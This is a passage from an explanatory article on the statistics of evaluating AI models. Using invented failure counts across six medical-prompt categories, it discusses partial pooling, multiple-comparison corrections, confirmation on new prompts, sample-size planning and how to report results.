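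In the NIST report AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues compared mixed models with simple averages, using simulated data and results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, the science test GPQA-Diamond and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. The two methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on all questions like those in the benchmarks. Both gave valid intervals, but the mixed model's were narrower. The extra precision depends on further assumptions, and NIST reports it for mixed models that are well specified. The comparison mainly covered accuracy on whole benchmarks, so it only indirectly supports pooling six small categories.

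### How six categories make the estimate unstable

A single failure can completely change the amount of pooling. Suppose one of the five dose failures had instead been a drug-interaction failure, or the reverse. Every row of this table has a total of 12 failures.

| Failures on doses and on drug interactions (invented data) | Observed dose rate | Weight of the prior, in prompts | Pooled dose rate |
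|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 40% | Unlimited | 20% |
| 5 and 2 | 50% | 17 | 31% |
| 6 and 1 | 60% | 5 | 47% |

In the first row, the observed variance equals what chance alone would produce, so the method estimates no difference between the categories and gives them all the overall rate. If the six rates in the original data are treated as draws from a bell curve, a rough 95% interval for ρ runs from 0 to about 0.9. Over that interval, the pooled dose rate could be anywhere from 20% to almost 50%.

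Ecologists have studied this problem because they often have only a few sites or species. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, examined models with two to eight groups and noted that the estimate of variance between groups can be imprecise. A common guideline is to have at least five groups. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simulations that having fewer than five did little harm to estimates of the fixed effects. That finding doesn't help the evaluator, who wants to know about the categories themselves, which are the random effects.

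A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on the variance between categories and averages over all plausible values instead of choosing one value of ρ. This prevents the abrupt jump to complete pooling. *Analysis of variance* points out that using a point estimate of zero understates the uncertainty about the groups, but warns that in such cases the answer is sensitive to the prior.

Priors that seem neutral can have strong effects. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) describes a popular prior that many people think is flat but that heavily favours very small variances. A uniform prior can instead give implausibly large variances when there are only about three groups.

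The first HiBayES example used a prior that makes large differences between domains improbable. It had thousands of responses, enough to outweigh the prior. If an evaluator applied the same prior to the invented example, the pooled dose rate would end up within about a percentage point of the overall rate, almost entirely because of the prior.

An evaluator can address this by showing readers how the estimate changes with the prior. With an overall rate of 20%, the estimated dose rate is 40% if the prior is worth 5 prompts, 31% if it is worth 17, and 25% if it is worth 50. An evaluator could also take the prior from earlier tests of similar models, which would contain more categories. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) had only five tasks. Its researchers fitted models with and without pooling across tasks, and chose the pooled model based on how well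 it predicted held-out results.

### When one category really is exceptional

Pooling improves the estimates on average, but it can make the estimate for an unusual category worse. Suppose the true failure rate on doses is 50%, and the evaluator uses a fixed prior equivalent to 17 prompts with a 20% failure rate. With ten dose prompts, the pooled estimate will average 31%. If the developer blocks any topic with an estimated rate above 40%, it will block doses only if the model fails at least 8 of the 10 prompts. That happens in 5% of tests, whereas the unpooled rate would exceed 40% in 62% of them.

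Fogliato and colleagues similarly caution against using their intervals to test hypotheses about individual subgroups. The intervals contain the true value at the stated rate only on average over the subgroups, so the worst subgroup's interval may miss it much more often. Their method also minimises the average error over all subgroups, which is the wrong aim for someone interested in only a few of them.

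Medical researchers face the same difficulty in *basket trials*, which test one drug on several types of cancer, often with few patients of each type. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (Jin, Riviere and colleagues, 2020) reports that pooling across cancer types increases power but tends to produce more false positives. If the drug works for most types, pooling makes it look effective for the exception too. In simulations in *Borrowing of information across patient subgroups in a basket trial* (2019), however, pooling reduced false positives when other groups gave consistent evidence that the drug did not work. Whether pooling helps therefore depends on how similar the groups are.

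One partial solution is to allow for exceptions in the model. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) uses a model in which each group can share information with the others or be estimated separately. Another is to pool only similar categories. For example, an evaluator might pool doses with drug interactions but not with mental health. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools subdomains within each domain but not across domains, then combines the domains using weights that reflect how people use the language model. But six categories provide little data for either solution.

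All of these methods assume that the pooled categories are *exchangeable*, meaning that the evaluator has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect one to have a higher rate than another. *From mechanism to phenotype*, a discussion of basket trials, says that researchers must justify this assumption explicitly, and rejects the common belief that Bayesian models solve the problem of small samples. If a pharmacist wrote the dose prompts to make the AI fail, they are not exchangeable with plain questions on other topics. The evaluator should then include the prompts' intended difficulty in the statistical model or leave doses out of the pool.

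Post hoc relabelling also breaks the assumption, because the evaluator already knows which category has the failures. If the evaluator splits off the four prompts on children's doses, all of which failed, the original prior gives the new category an estimated failure rate of 7.4/21 = 35%. That is higher than the 31% for all dose prompts, although the model's responses haven't changed. Recalculating the prior would raise the estimate further, since the split also makes the categories look more different. Pooling lowers the new category's estimate from 100%, but it cannot account for the other splits the evaluator might have made.

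### Whether pooling replaces corrections for multiple comparisons

Luettgau and colleagues state that their models need no correction for multiple comparisons because the models estimate everything at once. The argument comes from Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. A Bonferroni correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens their intervals. A model with this kind of pooling, also called a *multilevel model*, moves the estimates towards one another, which also makes it harder for any difference to stand out.

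In the simplest version, where every category has the same variance due to chance, pooling multiplies the z statistic for a difference between categories by

1 / √(1 + variance due to chance / variance between categories)

In the invented example, the two variances are about 0.015 and 0.009, so the factor is 0.61. The z statistic for doses against the rest falls from 2.6 to about 1.6, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

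Pooling can also pull a striking category's estimated failure rate closer to the average when more categories are tested and no others stand out. Suppose the test had 14 more categories of ten prompts each, with an average failure rate of 20% and no more variation than chance would produce. The variance over all 20 categories would be about 0.018. The prior would then be worth about 67 prompts, and the pooled dose rate would fall from 31% to 24%.

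Gelman and colleagues tested the idea in 1,000 simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects differed only a little between schools. The researchers compared every pair of schools in each simulation.

| Result in the simulations with small differences | Separate estimates | Multilevel model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one significant difference | 47% | 5% |
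| Share of all comparisons that were significant | 7% | 0.5% |
| Significant differences in the right direction | 63% | 89% |

The model pools less when the true differences are large. Applied to mathematics scores for US states, it supported more confident comparisons than a false discovery rate correction did.

This is strong evidence for pooling under favourable conditions, since the simulation drew the true effects from a bell curve, as the multilevel model assumed. Gelman and colleagues reject the aim of limiting false positives because they doubt that true differences are ever exactly zero. They care more about errors in the direction or size of a difference. A regulator who wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly naming any category still needs a method that guarantees that limit.

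Pooling can support such a guarantee if researchers check it separately. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) describes a multilevel model with an adjustable threshold for each claim. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the power.

A Bayesian analysis does not by itself correct for multiple comparisons. *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (2010) considers a search for the variables that affect an outcome. If researchers give each variable a fixed 50% prior chance of mattering, adding more variables brings no extra protection against false positives. They get that protection if they instead use the data to estimate what share of the variables matter. Similarly, if researchers computed six separate Bayesian intervals with flat priors, the other categories would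 not affect the dose estimate.

The model must also pool the differences that the researchers want to interpret. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how laypeople, several groups of experts and two AI models rated scientific claims. They cited Gelman and colleagues as a reason not to correct for multiple comparisons. But their statistical model had random effects only for the participants and the claims. The seven groups they compared were fixed effects, so the model did not pull the group differences towards one another. They also argued that they had preregistered their analyses, a reason that does not depend on pooling.

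*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used models with a random effect for each prompt to account for repeated runs, and still applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to its main tests. This was the safer choice because the random effect handles the dependence between runs but does not correct for making several comparisons between test conditions.

Pooling can therefore replace a correction when the evaluator wants good estimates of all the categories, includes every category searched, and has a believable distribution for their true rates. If the true rates of many categories followed the Beta distribution in the invented example, the categories with 5 failures in 10 prompts would have an average true rate of 31%, whether the evaluator chose them at random or because they looked worst.

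Six categories are too few to check whether that distribution is right. The pooled estimate of 31% is still a more sensible guess than 50% for the failure rate on doses, as long as the evaluator reports how the estimate changes with the prior. The evaluator should still use an adjusted P value, which is 0.12 here, to decide whether to claim that doses differ from the rest.

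## Checking a suspected weakness on new prompts and reporting it

The adjusted P value of 0.12 and the pooled failure rate of 31% are both based on the same ten prompts about medication doses. More analysis of those ten cannot show whether the model is weak on dose questions in general, so the evaluator has to test it on new prompts.

### Why the old prompts are not enough

Running the ten dose prompts again tests whether the result is stable, but adds almost no information about how the AI handles other dose questions. If the AI looked weak on doses only because of the particular prompts in the test, it will look weak again on the same prompts.

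*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small models repair their own code, includes a rerun of this kind. In the first run, 28 of 290 cases favoured one type of feedback and 10 favoured another, a net difference of 18. When the models generated new responses to the same cases, the split was 25 to 7, the same net difference. The paper describes this as agreement on a fixed sample, which is all a rerun on the same cases can establish.

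A failure that recurs every time a prompt is rerun may still disappear later. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, such as "required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law wrong. The researchers ran those seven questions ten more times each, and the model failed all 70 times. By April, its error rate on the 68 questions had fallen from 10% to 1.5% under the same model name. The researchers work for a company that develops an alternative to using models for such decisions, so they had an interest in showing that models are unstable. They also withdrew an earlier finding about reasoning effort when it did not recur under closer testing.

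Splitting the 60 prompts in half, to find the weakness in one half and confirm it in the other, would leave too few in each half: five dose prompts and 25 others. Even if the true failure rates were 50% for dose prompts and 14% for the others, Fisher's test on the second half would give P < 0.05 only 35% of the time. With true rates of 31% and 18%, the pooled estimates, it would do so 8% of the time. The evaluator in the example also formed the suspicion after seeing all 60 results, so neither half can test it independently.

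### Running the confirmation test

1. Write a plan that states the category rule, the predicted direction, the definition of a failure, the number of prompts and a single statistical test. Here the prediction is that the model fails more often on doses than on the other five topics.
2. Ask people who have not seen the failures to write new dose prompts. Give them the category rule but not the old prompts.
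3. Ask the same people to write prompts for the other topics, following the same instructions on length, style and difficulty.
4. Put all the prompts in random order and run them over the same period, on one model version with one set of settings.
5. Have graders score the responses without telling them which category is under suspicion.
6. Run the planned test once and report the result, whatever it is.

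Someone who has read the five failures will tend to write new prompts that closely copy them. If four of the five involved adding up earlier doses, the new set might consist mostly of sums, and a high failure rate would show a weakness in sums. If the evaluator has access to users' questions, drawing prompts from them at random avoids this problem.

Running both groups over the same period guards against changes in the model or the service. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave models engineering problems, including some with physically impossible designs. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible spinning disks in one run and 13 of the same 18 nine days later. An evaluator who compared new dose prompts with last month's results for other topics could mistake a shift of that size for a difference between topics.

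The new test should exclude the old results. The evaluator singled out doses because of the five failures, so adding the old results to the new counts would bias the new P value. Using only the new prompts also keeps that selection from inflating the estimated gap.

A set of new prompts can serve as a confirmation only once. Suppose the model does no worse on doses overall, but the evaluator notices that it failed on most of the new prompts about children. That finding is also exploratory, so confirming it requires another set of prompts. *Before the Choice* (2026), which follows this rule, tested whether a small program could identify an option that a model had not chosen from the model's internal activity. The program failed the planned test on 293 pairs of examples, and the paper rules out using that test set to choose new methods. The follow-up was an attempt to explain the failure and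 did not count as a second attempt at confirmation.

### How many new prompts to write

The number of prompts depends on how large the true gap is. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, with equal groups, the usual approximation is

prompts per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the assumed true failure rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With the observed rates of 50% and 14%, this is

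7.85 × (0.25 + 0.12) / 0.36² = 23 prompts per group

With the pooled rates, which are 31.1% and 17.8% before rounding, it is

7.85 × (0.214 + 0.146) / 0.133² = 160 prompts per group

| Assumed failure rates (doses and the rest) | Gap in points | Prompts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 14%, as observed | 36 | 23 |
| 38% and 18% | 20 | 76 |
| 31% and 18%, after partial pooling | 13 | 160 |
| 25% and 18% | 7 | 537 |

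The observed gap is probably wider than the true gap, so it is a poor basis for planning the new test. If the evaluator wrote 23 prompts per group and the true gap was 13 points, the test would detect it only about one time in five. The developer might then conclude from the failed confirmation that the weakness was never there.

Fisher's test needs more prompts than the formula gives, about 31 per group instead of 23, or 177 instead of 160. A one-sided test, which detects only a higher failure rate on doses, would need about 126 per group instead of 160 by the original formula, but the evaluator has to choose it in the plan. If dose prompts take more work because a pharmacist must check each one, 117 of them with 351 prompts on other topics would give about the same power as 160 of each.

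A developer who would retrain the model only for a gap of 20 points or more could plan for 76 prompts per group and accept that the test may miss a smaller gap.

Suppose the evaluator writes 160 prompts per group, and the model fails on 48 of the dose prompts (30%) and 29 of the others (18%). The gap is 12 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 21 and a P value of about 0.02. This P value needs no correction for multiple comparisons because the evaluator planned only one. If the model instead failed on 29 prompts in each group, the interval would run from −8 to 8 points. A gap of 36 points would then be very implausible, though the model could still have a small weakness on dose prompts.

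### What happened to findings tested on new material

Even findings with very small P values can fail to recur. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) studied how models respond when a user keeps pressing them to say or do something they should not. In three scripted conversations, models from different companies differed in six of 17 types of behaviour, such as acknowledging the user's feelings, with P values of 0.001 or less after correction. Parikh then wrote six new conversations for a preregistered replication, in which four of the six differences appeared again.

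Parikh had tried eight candidate conversations on 11 models and kept the six on which the models disagreed. That is reasonable for studying how models differ, but it makes differences between companies easier to find. An evaluator who selected new dose prompts by whether a model failed on them would invalidate the test, because the selection would determine the failure rate.

Yang and Wang's finding held on one type of problem but not on another. Opus 5 rejected 10 of 20 impossible steel beams when the whole reply had a single "solved" or "cannot solve" label, and 14 when each answer had its own label. With separate labels, it again rejected four more of 20 new impossible beams, but three fewer of 20 new disks. Across the 40 new designs, it rejected 19 with one label and 20 with separate labels.

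The main planned comparison in that experiment was less informative. Its prompts told the models the physical limit and whether the design exceeded it, and the models rejected almost every impossible design with either format, so there was little room for the format to make a difference. A confirmation test of dose prompts would have the same problem if the new prompts were so easy, or so hard, that the model did equally well on every topic.

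Sometimes researchers can predict a weak category before any test. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) registered a prediction that each of five models would fail on specialist questions at least 10 percentage points more often than on general ones. The models failed on 57.4% of the specialist questions they attempted and 34.0% of the general ones, and the gap was between 21 and 25 points for every model. Because the researchers registered the prediction before anyone scored the responses, this gap is better evidence than one found by searching.

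Specialist knowledge may not have caused the gap, because over half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, while most of the general ones were trivia questions. Sadi and colleagues list nine departures from their registered plan. The most important is that they relabelled 247 answers after discovering that raters had mostly marked requests for clarification as errors. Because they also published the original labels, readers can check whether the changes favoured the prediction.

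### A table and two sentences

A results table should show how the evaluator found each result. This one gives the original hypothetical data, with one run per prompt. It also includes "urgent requests", the category the evaluator created after reading the failures.

| Category (invented data) | Label assigned | Prompts | Runs of each | Failures | Failure rate (95% interval) | Difference from the rest, in points (95% interval) | Raw P | Adjusted P | Comparison |
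|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication doses | Before the run | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50% (24 to 76) | +36 (7 to 63) | 0.021 | 0.12 | Exploratory |
| Drug interactions | Before the run | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20% (6 to 51) | 0 (−19 to 32) | 1 | 1 | Exploratory |
| Emergency symptoms | Before the run | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20% (6 to 51) | 0 (−19 to 32) | 1 | 1 | Exploratory |
| Pregnancy | Before the run | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10% (2 to 40) | −12 (−28 to 20) | 0.67 | 1 | Exploratory |
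| Mental health | Before the run | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10% (2 to 40) | −12 (−28 to 20) | 0.67 | 1 | Exploratory |
| Nutrition | Before the run | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10% (2 to 40) | −12 (−28 to 20) | 0.67 | 1 | Exploratory |
| Urgent requests | After reading the failures | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50% (24 to 76) | +36 (7 to 63) | 0.021 | Not calculable | Exploratory |

The failure rates have Wilson intervals and the differences have Newcombe intervals. The raw P values come from Fisher's test, and Holm's procedure adjusts them for the six topics but doesn't adjust the intervals. Urgent requests have no adjusted P value because nobody can count the other labels the evaluator might have invented. A note below the table should give the model version, dates, pass rule, grader and source of the prompts. If the evaluator later runs a confirmation test, the table should show it in a separate row, marked as planned, and keep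 the exploratory row.

Writing "The model is significantly worse at medication safety, where it fails half the time (P = 0.021)" would overstate the results in this table.

A proper report would read, "The model failed on 5 of 10 prompts about medication doses and 7 of 50 others, a difference of 36 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 63). But we picked this comparison from six after seeing the results (adjusted P = 0.12) and have not yet tested it on new prompts."

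### How three recent studies reported uncertain results

In *PresenceBench*, Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of the user's current state, such as how focused or steady the user was. When models received both this description and instructions for adapting to it, 6 of 72 cases fell below a minimum safety standard, compared with 1 of 72 when they received neither. The difference was 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7. Fisher's test gave P = 0.116, which Holm's procedure raised to 0.579. The researchers called the result "hypothesis-generating" and did not claim that the instructions reduced or improved safety.

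That wording fits the evidence. If the true rates equalled the observed ones, the study would have needed about 147 cases per group for 80% power, twice as many as it had. But cautious wording can also play down an unwelcome result. The researchers' company developed the state description, and the interval is compatible with a serious increase in unsafe answers. Publishing the counts and the interval next to the P value lets readers judge for themselves. The plan for the full benchmark includes a larger safety sample.

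*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* tested an instruction telling four models to check whether they had enough clinical information before answering. In the planned main analysis, unsafe, overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. The 13 corrected tests covered the overall result, four models, three datasets and five kinds of case. All remained significant except the test for cases with complete information, where the reduction was 6.7 percentage points (−1.8 to 15.2, adjusted P = 0.16).

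The paper takes this as consistent with the instruction working mainly when information is missing. One non-significant subgroup would not support that on its own, but the published intervals allow a direct comparison. In cases from the same dataset with test results removed, the reduction was 27.8 points, which is 21 points larger than in the non-significant subgroup, with a rough interval from 9 to 33. The size of the main effect is less certain. When a second AI judge scored the same answers, the overall reduction was 13.1 points instead of 24.7, so a results table needs to name the judge.

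Yang and Wang made 40 paired comparisons of how changes to the prompt affected the models. They had specified 28 of these in writing before the main test and added the other 12 after seeing earlier results. Two effects remained significant after Holm's correction over all 40 comparisons. A third, for Gemini 3.8 Flash on beams, was significant only when the correction covered just the 28 planned comparisons. Reporting both versions shows readers that the Gemini result depends on which comparisons the correction covers, which they could not work out from the 40 P values without knowing which comparisons were planned.

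One large improvement was not statistically significant after the strict correction. It occurred when the prompt was changed to tell the models that a wrong answer would lose nine points and a correct one would gain one. With this prompt, Opus 5 went from rejecting 9 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, without rejecting any valid ones. The adjusted P value over the 40 tests was 0.14, but an evaluator should still follow up an improvement that large on new designs.

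### Acting before confirmation

A developer does not always need to wait for a confirmation test. Suppose one of the five dose failures was a reply that approved a toxic amount of paracetamol for a child. That reply is dangerous whatever the category's P value. Even if the model failed on 20% of questions in every category, so that no category was weaker than the others, the developer would still have to stop it from approving overdoses.

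Rare failures can do a lot of harm when many people use a model. If 10,000 people a month ask about doses and the model approves a dangerous amount 0.1% of the time, ten people a month get that advice. An evaluator would need about 1,600 new prompts for an 80% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Waiting for a statistically significant difference between categories could expose users to the problem for months.

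*PresenceBench* includes a case in which a user who has had headaches for several days reports sudden weakness on one side of the body and trouble speaking, which are signs of a stroke. A model that has just learned that the user has little energy might soften its advice, but it must still tell the user to get emergency care. A single reply advising the user to wait until tomorrow would be serious enough to justify changing the instructions, even though the overall difference in safety failures was not significant.

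Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, based practical advice on individual failures without ranking categories. They asked five chatbots 30 questions about mouth ulcers, covering seven topics, and clinicians judged 16 of the 150 answers potentially unsafe or misleading. They reported failure rates by topic only as a description, because each topic had few questions and some had more than others. They identified problems in the answers, including false reassurance and delayed referral, and recommended prominent advice on when to see a clinician and on medicines in pregnancy.

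The developer should first have a pharmacist verify the failure by reading the question and the reply, and checking that the reference answer is right and that the grader applied the pass rule correctly. Rerunning the prompt then shows how often the model fails on that question. Even one dangerous reply in 50 runs may justify a fix if many users ask the same thing.

How much evidence the developer needs also depends on the fix. A warning on dose answers is easy to add and remove, so it needs less evidence than blocking all dose questions, which would deprive users of correct answers too. Fixes can also cause new failures. In the clinical-prompting study, the instruction to check for missing information reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's correct diagnoses from 75% to 17% on cases that contained enough information. The developer should therefore test the fixed model on new dose prompts and on questions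 that the old version answered well.

If the developer retrains the model on the failed prompts before the confirmation test, a low failure rate on new dose prompts might mean that the fix worked or that the model was never especially weak on doses. Running the same new prompts on a saved copy of the old version would help distinguish these explanations.
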